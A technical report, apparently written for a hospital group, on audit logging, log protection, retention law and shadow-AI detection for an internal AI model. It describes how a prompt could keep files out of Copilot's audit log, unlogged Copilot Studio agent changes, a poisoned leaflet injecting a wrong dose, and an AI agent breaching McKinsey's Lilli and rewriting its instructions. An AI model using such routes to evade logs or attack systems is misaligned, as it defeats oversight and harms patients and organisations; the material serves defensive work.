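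OpenTelemetry's field names for generative AI are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and version 1.40 added a span for document retrieval. In May, the company found no public timeline for a stable version. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Both sources come from companies that sell related software, but OpenTelemetry also labels the conventions as in development on its own pages. The hospital can still use them if every record states which version it follows. Otherwise, a search for an old field name would miss all the newer records without any warning.

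Wang also points out that software produces spans only where it is set up to do so. A gateway in front of the model can record calls to the model, but not a search that the assistant ran by itself. Monitoring tools may keep only a sample of requests to save space. With a 1% sample, the hospital would have a 1% chance of finding the nurse's question, so the audit log has to keep every request.

### Three questions the record should answer

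After an incident, somebody will ask who saw a particular document. Suppose incident report 208 was open to all staff for a week by mistake. For a document d, the investigator collects the users from every record r in which a passage of d reached the model:

saw(d) = {user(r) : d ∈ sent(r)}.

This set includes people whose answers used nothing from the report, and the investigator can remove them by reading the answers. It leaves out anyone who received an answer by email and anyone who opened the file directly. Only the file store's log records direct access.

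The second question is which answers a poisoned file affected. Suppose the supplier's leaflet reached the model in 40 requests. Users then asked 60 more questions in the same conversations, and the assistant sent the model the earlier answers each time, so those 60 answers also need checking. Three users saved an answer as a new file, and the assistant's search returned those files in 25 other requests. That makes 125 answers to check, of which a log search for the leaflet's number alone would find only 40. At two minutes each, checking them all takes just over four hours.

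To trace the saved answers, the hospital needs to store the request identifier with any file the assistant creates. It also needs to record the leaflet's version numbers, since the supplier may have sent a harmless version first and a poisoned one second.

Finally, investigators may need to know which permissions an agent used. If somebody stole the assistant's own credentials on Monday and the hospital revoked them on Tuesday, the investigator lists every token issued in the assistant's name in between, with the tool calls made under each. The same search is also useful when nothing has gone wrong. If the assistant has not changed a calendar in 90 days and about nine million prompts, the hospital can revoke its permission to do so.

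How a product logs events affects these searches. Microsoft notes that a single action in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, can trigger several log entries, so an investigator who counts entries will overestimate the number of actions. To find the records of one AI application in Microsoft's audit portal, an administrator has to export a larger set and filter it offline. The hospital should build its own log so that staff can search it directly by user, document and token.

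### How Copilot left files out of its audit log

All three searches fail if the software doesn't log every access, and for a time Microsoft 365 Copilot did not. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes the fault. Its author, Zack Korman, works at Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring. On 4 July 2025, he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file appearing in the audit log. He could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its summary. An employee about to join a competitor could have read any file they were allowed to open without leaving a record. Korman found the fault by accident while testing his company's software, so other users had probably triggered it without knowing.

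He reported it to Microsoft the same day, and Microsoft told him in August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. He asked for a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In the reply he quotes, Microsoft said it issues these numbers when customers have to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. After he pointed to the company's published policy, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August, it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

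heise online's *AI assistant*, a German press report, accuses Microsoft of breaking an earlier promise to issue CVE numbers for cloud services even when customers need do nothing. The promise covered critical vulnerabilities, however, and Korman accepts that the decision fits the company's policy once the flaw has the lower rating. His complaint about the silence is stronger. A hospital that relied on the log to find out who had read a patient's file could have reached the wrong conclusion, and without a notice it had no reason to look again. Microsoft also had earlier warning, because Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024.

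Korman sells security products and is the source for Microsoft's side of the exchange, but Microsoft's fix supports his main finding. He doesn't estimate how many records were incomplete. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix only once, with a prompt that asked for a summary without a link or reference, and the audit record listed the files. The article also reports that a separate record in the user's mailbox contained the list of files and the encoded text of the conversation, which investigators can compare with the audit log.

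Korman doesn't give a cause. The symptoms would fit a program that took its list of files from the links in the answer rather than from the search itself, but this is a guess. Whatever the cause, a user's wording should never affect what the system logs. Investigators also need to know that when Copilot reads a file, the log shows a Copilot interaction, not an ordinary file access.

A second gap concerned changes to agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio failed to log four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. These were changes to an agent's sign-in requirement, conversation logging, sharing and publication. Someone with editing rights could have removed the sign-in requirement, switched off conversation logging, published the agent and then questioned it anonymously, leaving no record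 of the changes or the conversation.

Microsoft reproduced the gap in September 2025 and fixed it by early October. In November, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that two of the four events were missing again. One of them later reappeared, but only some of the time. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it could not reproduce this. Only the later fault is still in dispute.

The hospital can copy Datadog's test, in which researchers carried out each documented action, waited 24 hours and looked for the log entry. Every night, a script could use a test account to read a marked file through each of the assistant's tools and change one harmless setting. A second script could look for the entries the next day. The hospital can also compare the logs of two separate programs. If the search service and the file store both log the final permission check on each passage, a difference between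 their totals means that one of them is losing records.

When the log server is unavailable, the assistant can keep its records in a local queue, which would grow by at most 4 GB a day. If it cannot write to the queue, it can stop answering. ANSSI wants staff to have a way of working without the AI system, so an hour without the assistant should be tolerable.

### Storing the text or only the identifiers

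An average record in the hospital takes up about 40 KB:

| Part of the record | Size |
|---|---|
| Ten retrieved passages | 20 KB |
| Question and earlier conversation | 9 KB |
| Standing instructions | 5 KB |
| Answer before and after filtering | 4 KB |
| Identifiers, versions, decisions and hashes | 2 KB |

At 100,000 interactions a day, the full log grows by 4 GB a day, or about 1.5 TB a year. The last row alone comes to 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year.

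Microsoft's general audit log leaves out the text of conversations. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* defends this choice because including the text would let administrators read private conversations and let an attacker who took over an administrator's account collect them. Compliance managers can view the transcripts in a separate tool.

With the smaller log, an investigator could still find the people who received answers based on report 208, the 125 requests that the leaflet may have affected and the permissions the assistant used. But the investigator could not tell which of the 125 answers contained the doubled dose, so the hospital would have to contact every recipient. The investigator also could not see whether an employee had been asking about a colleague's illness, or whether a hidden instruction had worked. The leaflet would also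 be harder to discover, because finding it may require searching all the answers for the wrong dose.

Investigators can recover very little of this from hashes. If the nurse had kept an exact copy of the answer she received, they could prove that the assistant had sent it by matching the copy's hash to the one in the log. If even a space had changed, the hashes would not match. Without a copy, nobody can recover the answer from its hash.

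Most of the 40 KB is repetition, so a middle option is to store every version of each passage and of the standing instructions once, and put only their identifiers in the record with the question and the answer. That takes about 7 KB per interaction, or 256 GB a year, plus the store of versions. To rebuild the text sent to the model, a program reassembles the pieces and checks the hash of the result against the one in the record. This only works while the hospital keeps all the old versions and the program that assembled the text.

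For the hospital group, the saving hardly justifies the risk, since 1.5 TB fits on one ordinary disk. A bank with a hundred times the traffic would produce about 146 TB a year and might decide differently. A better reason to choose the smaller log is that a thief could do more damage with the larger one. The hospital group can keep both, with the identifiers in a log for everyday searches and the full text in a separate store under the same request numbers.

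### Why the model gave that answer

Even a complete log doesn't explain why the model produced a particular answer. ANSSI uses the French data protection authority's definition of explicability, which requires being able to link the objects involved and identify the criteria the system used to produce a result. The log records the links, from the nurse's question to the leaflet to the answer, but not the criteria, which are spread across billions of numbers in the model's weights.

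Investigators can learn more by sending the stored text to the same version of the model 20 times, then another 20 times without the leaflet. If 17 answers double the dose with the leaflet and none do without it, the leaflet is almost certainly responsible. They need many runs because the model's answers vary. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the random seed, the starting number for the model's random choices, but state only that the same seed makes the same result more likely. Because the stored text may contain patient data, the tests should run inside the production environment, with the tools disconnected.

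This requires the hospital to keep its old models for as long as it may need to investigate their answers. Twelve monthly copies of a 140 GB model take up about 1.7 TB, which is more than the full logs for a year. If the hospital saves each fine-tuned version as an adapter, it needs one copy of the original model and 3.6 GB of adapters a year.

The test would still not explain why the model followed the leaflet and not the protocol, even though both were in the same text. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the hospital can log that too, but the same model generates this reasoning, and it may not describe what determined the answer. Wang makes the related point that these records do not expose a model's private reasoning. Even without an explanation, the hospital can remove the leaflet from the index and warn everyone who received the wrong dose.

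## Protecting, keeping and reviewing the logs

The log that lets the hospital group trace a wrong dose also collects 100,000 questions and answers a day, many of them about named patients. Within weeks it holds more sensitive text than any other part of the assistant. An investigator wants a complete log that goes back years, but a patient whose diagnosis appears in it would rather the hospital deleted it soon.

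### Conversations left open to outsiders

At least six services left chat logs or stored conversations open to outsiders in 2025 and 2026. The table gives the finders' own figures, as reported by Wiz, a cloud security company, for DeepSeek; Malwarebytes (2025) for Vyro AI; 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* for Chat & Ask AI; HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* for Bondu; The Stack for McKinsey; and Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* for 302.ai.

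| Service | Reported | Cause | What outsiders could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, a chatbot | January 2025 | Log database without a password | Over 1 million log lines, including chats and access keys |
| Vyro AI, image and chat apps | September 2025 | Log server without a password | 116 GB of user logs |
| Chat & Ask AI, a chat app | January 2026 | Storage that let anyone register as an approved user | 300 million messages from over 25 million people |
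| Bondu, talking toys | January 2026 | Web console open to any Google account | Over 50,000 conversations with children |
| Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant | March 2026 | 22 entry points without a login, one of which passed commands to the database | Over 46 million messages and 728,000 files |
| 302.ai, a reseller of AI models | 2026 | Public storage folder | Over 144,000 chat logs among 17.6 million files |

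All of these cases came from missing logins or careless settings, which have exposed databases for decades, and none involved tricking a model. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* calls one such exposure a familiar mistake "amplified" by the practice of logging every interaction. The mistake is also common. The researcher who found the Chat & Ask AI flaw then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

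Outsiders found all six exposures. Companies seldom publicise the ones they find themselves, so the list doesn't show how often exposures happen. It also doesn't show that anyone stole the data. The finders are mostly security firms, which have an interest in reporting large numbers, and their counts include every accessible message, whether or not anyone read it.

Lilli is the closest parallel to the hospital's assistant because it searches McKinsey's internal documents for the firm's staff. An AI agent that CodeWall, a security start-up, directed at McKinsey got into the database in two hours for $20 of computing. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. McKinsey fixed it within hours and said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that anyone had accessed client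 data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* lists the vulnerability as confirmed and the exposure of messages and files as CodeWall's allegation.

Lilli has more than 43,000 users, according to DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026). The hospital has far fewer, but at 100,000 questions and 100,000 answers a day, it would store 46 million messages in under eight months.

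Vyro AI's server held only two to seven days of logs. A thief who copied the hospital's logs would get 700,000 interactions if they covered seven days, compared with 36.5 million if they covered a full year. But keeping logs briefly protects little against a thief who returns repeatedly. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* reports that search engines had indexed Vyro's server as early as February, so somebody could have collected new logs every few days for months.

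### Who can write, read and delete

One flaw in Lilli exposed the chats, files and user accounts and let the agent rewrite 95 sets of standing instructions. The hospital should therefore put the audit log on a server with its own network, accounts and administrators. Platform administrators have no account there, and the assistant's services can add records but can't read, change or delete them. For systems on the internet, ANSSI advises against running the logging server on the same hypervisor as the firewalls.

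The interface still needs its own small store of chat history, because nurses want to return to earlier conversations. Chat & Ask AI and Lilli exposed conversations like these. The hospital can keep the history for 30 days and have the store check the user's token on every request.

Encrypting the disk protects the log if somebody steals the disk. It would not have stopped CodeWall's agent, because a database decrypts its contents for any query it accepts. The hospital can encrypt the text before it reaches the log server:

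1. Each morning, the service that writes the log creates a new random key and encrypts the day's text with it.
2. It encrypts the day's key with the log reviewers' public key and stores the result in a separate key store.
3. The reviewers hold the matching private key on a device that never connects to the assistant.

A thief who copies the whole log server gets the identifiers but none of the text. But reviewers must decrypt the text to search it. To find every answer with the doubled dose in 90 days of logs, they would have to decrypt 360 GB, which takes an hour at 100 MB a second. They can usually use the identifiers to narrow the search by document or date first.

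Masking, which replaces names and numbers with codes, is less dependable because the software misses some names, as it does in fine-tuning data. It can also destroy evidence an investigator needs, such as whether the assistant mixed up two patients. The hospital should keep the encrypted original and give masked copies to engineers who want to study how staff use the assistant. No investigator needs passwords or access keys, and they often have a recognisable format, so the hospital's program should delete them before it writes the record. The DeepSeek and Vyro logs both contained such credentials, which a thief could have used to get into other systems.

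The two log reviewers need the data protection officer's approval to open any text. They give a case number and list the logged requests they want to read, and the key device unlocks only the days those requests were made. Each reading creates a record in a separate log, which the data protection officer checks and the reviewers can't edit.

Recording who reads the log also helps show whether a thief has read it. Suppose the hospital finds that its log was left unprotected and thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody read it. If its access records would capture 90% of such visits and they show none, the chance falls to about 1%. Without access records, the chance stays at 10%. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* lists unanswered questions about the 302.ai case, such as how long the folder was unprotected and whether anybody else copied it. Cybernews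 found the folder in early August and saw it closed a month later.

### Showing that nobody has changed the log

Wiz reported that the open DeepSeek database allowed full control, so an intruder could have edited the log as well as copied it. An administrator covering his own tracks could do the same at the hospital. A hash chain makes such changes visible. The hash stored with each entry covers the record and the hash before it:

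hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁).

In a toy version of a hash chain, each hash is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number of the document somebody opened, and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts at 5. Suppose an administrator opens confidential incident report 208 without a reason and later changes that log entry to 114, the ward protocol.

| Entry | Original document | Original hash | Altered document | Recalculated hash |
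|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 7 × 5 + 114 = 149, so 49 | 114 | 49 |
| 2 | 208 | 7 × 49 + 208 = 551, so 51 | 114 | 7 × 49 + 114 = 457, so 57 |
| 3 | 62 | 7 × 51 + 62 = 419, so 19 | 62 | 7 × 57 + 62 = 461, so 61 |

If someone altering the log changes only the document number in entry 2, the check fails there because the program calculates a hash of 57 but the stored hash is 51. If he also changes the stored hash to 57, the check fails at entry 3. If he recalculates every later hash as well, the chain becomes 49, 57, 61 and passes every test. Only somebody who noted earlier that the chain ended in 19 can tell that he rewrote it.

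The hospital therefore sends the latest hash once a minute to a machine with different administrators or to an outside timestamping service. At 32 bytes each, a year of these hashes takes up about 17 MB. An intruder can still alter the records written since the last copy, about 170 at busy times. The toy hash would also be easy to defeat, since documents 208 and 308 both give 51. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which there is no known way to find two records with the same hash.

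The chain shows where somebody changed the log but can't restore the original, so the hospital needs a second copy on storage that blocks changes for a fixed time. The chain also can't detect anything the software never recorded, such as the files missing from Copilot's audit log.

### How long the hospital must and may keep logs

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for systems it calls high-risk. *Article 12* (European Commission) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. *Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places the same duty on providers, the organisations that build them, and the hospital is both a provider and a deployer.

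These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of all three articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which affects ministries and probably public hospitals. Older guides that give August 2026 as the start date are out of date.

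An assistant that finds ward protocols is probably not high-risk. One that recommends a dose for a particular patient could count as a medical device, in which case the 2028 date would apply. The group should settle this with a lawyer before adding such a function.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs and keep it only as long as it needs it. The regulation sets no fixed period. ANSSI warns that logs of user data must comply with the GDPR, particularly on storage time, and refers readers to CNIL for the details. In 2021, CNIL recommended keeping ordinary system logs for six months to a year.

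The AI Act partly resolves the conflict, because its six-month rule applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act also leaves open most of what the logs must contain, although datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, notes that it lists specific fields for remote biometric identification, such as the data that led to a match. The hospital can reasonably argue that its smaller log of identifiers and permission decisions gives enough traceability, and delete the full text sooner. A regulator might disagree, so if the assistant becomes high-risk, the safer choice is to keep both for six months. Under a separate rule, banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

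Keeping logs for six months can be too short for an investigation. Anthropic found one of its test incidents about seven months after it happened, which was possible only because it still had the transcripts. That is a good reason to keep the identifiers for a year.

French hospitals must generally keep a patient's file for 20 years after the last visit. The log is not part of that file, so it should not automatically be kept as long. A doctor who relies on an AI system's answer should copy it into the patient's file with its request number. American health privacy law requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data. It also requires them to keep certain documentation for six years, but it is debatable whether that includes raw logs.

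Courts can suspend a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep new data ended that September. A hospital that relies on an outside provider's promise to delete has to allow for such orders, and its own logs can end up in court too. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists legal proceedings among the ways other people get to see chats. The deletion program should therefore let a lawyer freeze records by user, date or document, so that an order about one patient doesn't stop all deletion.

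For the hospital group, the schedule might be as follows.

| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history shown to the user | 30 days | Convenience |
| Full text, encrypted | 90 days; six months if high-risk | Investigating wrong answers and attacks |
| Old document and model versions | As long as the full text | Repeating a request exactly |
| Identifiers, versions and permission decisions | 12 months | Slow discoveries; the AI Act's minimum |
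| Record of who read the log | 3 years | Complaints about misuse |
| Material for an open incident or court order | Until the case closes | Evidence |
| Answers used in treatment | As long as the patient's record | Health-record law |

To delete a day's text, the hospital destroys that day's key, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in old backups. This works only if those backups don't include the key store. The hash chain can still be verified if it covers the encrypted text's hash and not the text itself. After 12 months, the hospital removes the oldest entries and keeps the last removed entry's hash as the chain's new starting point.

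### Alerts and the people who read them

The hospital can more easily decide how many alerts it can handle if it starts from the time its staff have to review them. Two reviewers who each spend two hours a day on alerts, at ten minutes per alert, can handle 24 a day, or 0.024% of the day's 100,000 interactions. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of interactions would produce 1,000 alerts and 167 hours of work a day. The hospital should therefore prefer rules that rarely flag interactions by mistake.

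| Pattern | Possible meaning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the numbering, a broken hash chain or a change to the logging settings | Somebody is tampering with the log | Very few |
| A request for an invented patient whose record exists only as bait | Snooping or a stolen account | Very few |
| 20 refusals for one user in an hour | Somebody is looking for a way past a filter | Few |
| 200 prompts from one user in a day, ten times the average | A script or a stolen account | Some |
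| An attempted tool call soon after the model reads outside text | Prompt injection | Some |
| Repeated searches for one colleague's name | Curiosity about a colleague's illness or pay | Many, since colleagues work together |

The last rule should trigger a weekly summary instead of an immediate alert. All six patterns depend mostly on identifiers, so a reviewer can often dismiss an alert without opening anyone's conversation. Alerts about reviewers go to the security officer.

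Rules only find problems their designers thought of, so reviewers should also read a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers share a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of that size is unlikely to include an attack that affects one answer in 100,000.

There is little evidence that organisations read their logs promptly, and some evidence that they don't. In the six exposures above, the warning came from outside. CodeWall's agent sent 15 trial queries to Lilli, and each returned an error message. According to its statement, McKinsey learned of the flaw from the researcher. Two organisations likewise learned from Anthropic that its models had broken in. These cases are a biased sample, because intrusions that are caught at once rarely make the news, but a review process still has to be able to catch signs such as repeated error messages.

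An alert also does little good if nobody acts on it, as with OpenAI's early warning before the Hugging Face intrusion. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks for a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, a route for escalation and a record of what happened, rather than the organisation chart that teams often present as proof of human oversight. At the hospital, the reviewer on duty should be able to revoke the assistant's identity without asking anyone, because staff can work without the assistant for an hour. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) also calls for independent assessments at least once a year, and the assessor could check how reviewers responded to a sample of alerts.

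### Staff who do not want to be watched

A log of someone's 20 prompts a day shows a lot about them. A nurse may ask about her own symptoms, draft a complaint about her manager or get help with a job application. CodeWall reported reading the search histories of individual McKinsey employees, which showed what they were working on. A manager with access to the hospital's log could learn as much about staff, and staff who expect that will ask a private chatbot on their phones instead.

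The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The GDPR requires organisations to explain how they use personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk. If the hospital bought software that scored employees based on their prompts, that software could itself be high-risk, because Annex III of the AI Act covers AI that evaluates workers' performance and behaviour.

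The group can agree on limits with staff representatives before launch. Under these limits, reviewers see a code in place of the staff number, and the data protection officer releases the name only when a case justifies it. Managers can't request logs to judge performance, and the group publishes how many conversations reviewers opened each quarter and why. Access to patient records is the exception, because patients have a strong claim to know which employee looked at their file. The hospital should record that access by name and tell staff that it does.

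## Monitoring devices for data sent to outside AI services

A junior doctor in the hospital group wants a plain-English version of a discharge letter for the patient's daughter, so she copies the letter into a free chatbot on her office computer. The records system logs that she opened the letter, which she was allowed to do. The group's own assistant is not involved, so its filters and permission checks do not run and its audit log records nothing. She has broken the hosting rules, which keep all hospital data out of public chatbots, but the group could detect this only on her computer or its internet connection.

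### How common it is

Security specialists call the use of unapproved AI tools at work "shadow AI". Most counts of it come from software on work devices, and the companies that publish them sell security products. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) has the broadest base, with data from almost a hundred contributors, though Verizon also sells network and security services. It reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reach AI services from accounts that don't belong to their employer. The 45% includes approved tools, but Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents it as use of unapproved AI, which overstates the problem.

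Other vendors' figures are hard to compare with these. Akamai bought LayerX, whose browser software controls how staff use AI. Akamai says that nearly 20% of employees on LayerX's platform used AI weekly and slightly more than 40% did so quarterly, so the comparison depends heavily on what Verizon counts as regular use. Akamai also says that 47.11% of workplace AI conversations run through personal identities. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that Netskope, which sells software that inspects staff's cloud traffic, found that 47% of AI users still rely on personal accounts at least partly. These two figures match only by coincidence, because the first counts conversations and the second counts people.

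Surveys avoid the sensors' blind spots but depend on honest answers. The largest survey cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 44% of respondents admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. People who hide their AI use from a manager may hide it from a survey too, so the 44% figure could be too low. A scholarly review, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), reports that Australian workers routinely put sensitive data into public tools.

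In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, three-quarters of employees who used unapproved AI said they had shared possibly sensitive information with it. A National Cybersecurity Alliance survey, which Thomson Reuters cites through a law firm and a software maker, put the share at 43% of all AI users. In such surveys, "sensitive" is a broad category that includes internal documents whose disclosure would do little harm.

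The vendors also disagree on what leaks most. Source code was the most common type of data in the 858,440 events that Verizon analysed, followed by images. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*, which appears to draw on Netskope's data, reports that personal, financial and health data made up 54% of violations. The customers may differ, and a detector counts only what it is configured to find.

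If Verizon's percentages applied to the hospital group, 2,250 of its 5,000 staff would use AI regularly on work devices, and about 1,500 of those would do so from personal accounts. This is a rough guess, but many organisations couldn't produce a count of their own. In IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, 68% of organisations lacked the governance to manage AI or detect unapproved use, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

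### Where a sensor can sit

| Sensor | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Text typed or pasted into a web page; the account in use | Other browsers, desktop programs and scripts |
| Device agent | Copied text, uploaded files and running programs, on any network | Retyped text, if it checks only the clipboard and files |
| Network proxy | Sites visited from the hospital's network; the text too, if it decrypts the traffic | Laptops used elsewhere, unless their traffic also runs through it; models that run on the laptop itself |
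| Gateway to the approved assistant | Full prompts and answers, with the user's identity | Everything sent anywhere else |

A browser extension reads the text before the browser encrypts it, so the doctor can't hide a letter by retyping it. The extension can also distinguish a personal login from a company one on the same site, which matters because staff may use an approved product through a private account. In a survey of 2,000 workers by BlackFog (2026), which sells software to prevent data theft, 34% said they used free versions of tools their company had approved.

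Browser extensions can also leak data. Akamai reports that nearly 75% of AI browser extensions request high or critical permissions. An extension with permission to read every page can send a patient record to its maker without anyone copying it, so a sensor that only detects pasting would miss the leak. The hospital should let staff install only extensions on an approved list.

A device agent (not an AI agent) is a background program with broad permissions on the computer. It can still monitor a laptop that a doctor takes home, which a proxy on the hospital's network can't do.

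A proxy is a server that relays all web traffic. Because the traffic is encrypted, the proxy can normally record only which site a computer contacts and how much it sends. To read the text, the hospital has to install its own certificate on every computer, so that the proxy can decrypt each message, check it and encrypt it again. This also exposes staff's banking passwords to the proxy, so the hospital should exempt banking sites. Canale and Soulis expect proxies that don't decrypt traffic to reveal less over time, because a new standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides even the site's name. Proxies also rely on catalogues of known applications. Microsoft's tool for discovering cloud applications lists more than 31,000 and can't find any that aren't listed.

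None of the four can monitor a private phone on a mobile network. A nurse can type a question into the phone, or photograph a hospital screen with it, and the hospital's equipment will not detect it.

Scripts that call a model are also hard to find, even on the hospital's own computers. A short program written by an employee has no installer and runs under the name of an ordinary programming language. Many harmless programs keep a connection open and run commands just as an AI agent does, so this behaviour is weak evidence of an agent. Canale and Soulis tested detection methods on one Windows workstation, using 12 artificial agents and "behavioural twins", which are the same programs connected to services unrelated to AI. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

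Canale and Soulis's detector scans once an hour and ignores browsers, so it complements a browser sensor. Only about one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently. If scans were independent, eight in a working day would have a 96% chance (1 − (2/3)⁸) of catching such an agent at least once. But a script that starts at ten past every hour and finishes within a minute might escape every scan. They concede that their test was too small to rank detectors.

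### Recognising patient data in a prompt

Once a sensor has the text, software has to decide whether it contains anything sensitive. The simplest method is to search for patterns. Suppose the hospital's patient numbers have ten digits and the last is calculated from the other nine. A search for any ten digits would also flag phone and invoice numbers. Checking the last digit removes roughly 90% of those false alarms, because a random number has only about a one in ten chance of ending in the right digit.

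Pattern matching detects data with a fixed form. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), which looked for leaked secrets in the source files of scientific papers, notes that patterns miss a password stated in an ordinary sentence. Patterns can miss identifying details in clinical prompts for the same reason. "The woman in bed 4 whose husband runs the bakery has tested positive" contains no name or patient number, but many local people could identify her.

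Fingerprinting software detects copied text by storing a hash of every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a protected document. A 100-word extract has 93 such runs. If a doctor changes one word in the middle, eight runs no longer match, but the other 85 do. If she changes every eighth word, none match, and a summary in her own words won't match either. Fingerprints also flag the standard sentences in every discharge letter unless the hospital excludes its template text first.

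Sensitivity labels are the easiest to check, because the software only has to read a mark on the file. They help when the doctor uploads a whole letter, provided that somebody labelled it and the software doesn't ignore the label, as Copilot did. If she pastes one paragraph, the label usually isn't copied with it.

Classifiers evaluate the meaning of text, so they may detect that "the woman in bed 4" refers to a patient. They have to run on the hospital's own machines, or the check itself would send patient data to an outside service.

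For the hospital, labels and checked patient numbers are reliable enough to block an upload automatically. Fingerprints and classifiers will flag more harmless text, so they are better suited to warnings.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose each of the 5,000 staff sends one prompt to an outside service per working day. That makes 100,000 in a month of 20 working days. If 1% contain patient data and a detector catches 90% of those, it raises 900 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000, it raises 1,980 false ones, and only 31% of its alerts are right. In general, if p is the share of prompts with patient data, s the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

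share of alerts that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

| Prompts with patient data | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 900 | 198 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 90 | 200 | 31% |

The false-alarm rate affects the share of correct alerts more than the catch rate does. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% while leaving the false-alarm rate at 2% would only lift that share from 31% to 33%. If training and a good internal assistant reduce the share of prompts with patient data from 1% to 0.1%, the share of correct alerts from the better detector in the table falls from 82% to 31%, even with the same software.

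The volume may be lower in practice. BetaNews reports an average of 18,000 prompts a month per organisation. At that rate, 100,000 prompts would take more than five months, but the percentages would stay the same.

At a 2% false alarm rate, the detector raises 144 alerts per working day, six times as many as the group's two log reviewers can handle. If the software instead shows the alert to the person who wrote the prompt, the 5,000 staff each see about one every seven weeks, which they can tolerate. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to warn users but not accurate enough to send cases to reviewers.

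Blocking falls in between. Nearly 100 wrongly blocked prompts a day would cause steady complaints, but the 10 a day from the better detector might be acceptable.

The hospital should measure these rates on its own kind of text before it blocks anything. It could write 300 prompts about invented patients and collect 2,000 harmless ones from volunteers. If the detector finds 270 of the 300, its catch rate is 90%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. If it wrongly flags four of the 2,000, its false-alarm rate is probably about 0.2% but could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%. If 1% of prompts contain patient data, between 65% and 95% of alerts would then be right. A test of this size can therefore rule out a bad detector, but it is too small to distinguish a good one from a very good one.

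### The alerts at CISA

In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. According to NDTV's *Trump's Indian-Origin Cyber Chief Uploaded Critical Files On ChatGPT*, which summarises the report, none of the files were classified, but they were marked "for official use only". The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, blocked ChatGPT for its other employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had special permission from CISA's information office. The agency's sensors flagged uploads several times in August 2025, and officials began reviewing the possible harm.

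CISA confirmed the permission, which it described as short-term and limited, but said that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025. If that is correct, either Politico's sources misdated the alerts or the sensors raised them weeks after the uploads, which would be a different kind of failure. Politico relied on unnamed officials, and the review's outcome wasn't public when the story was published.

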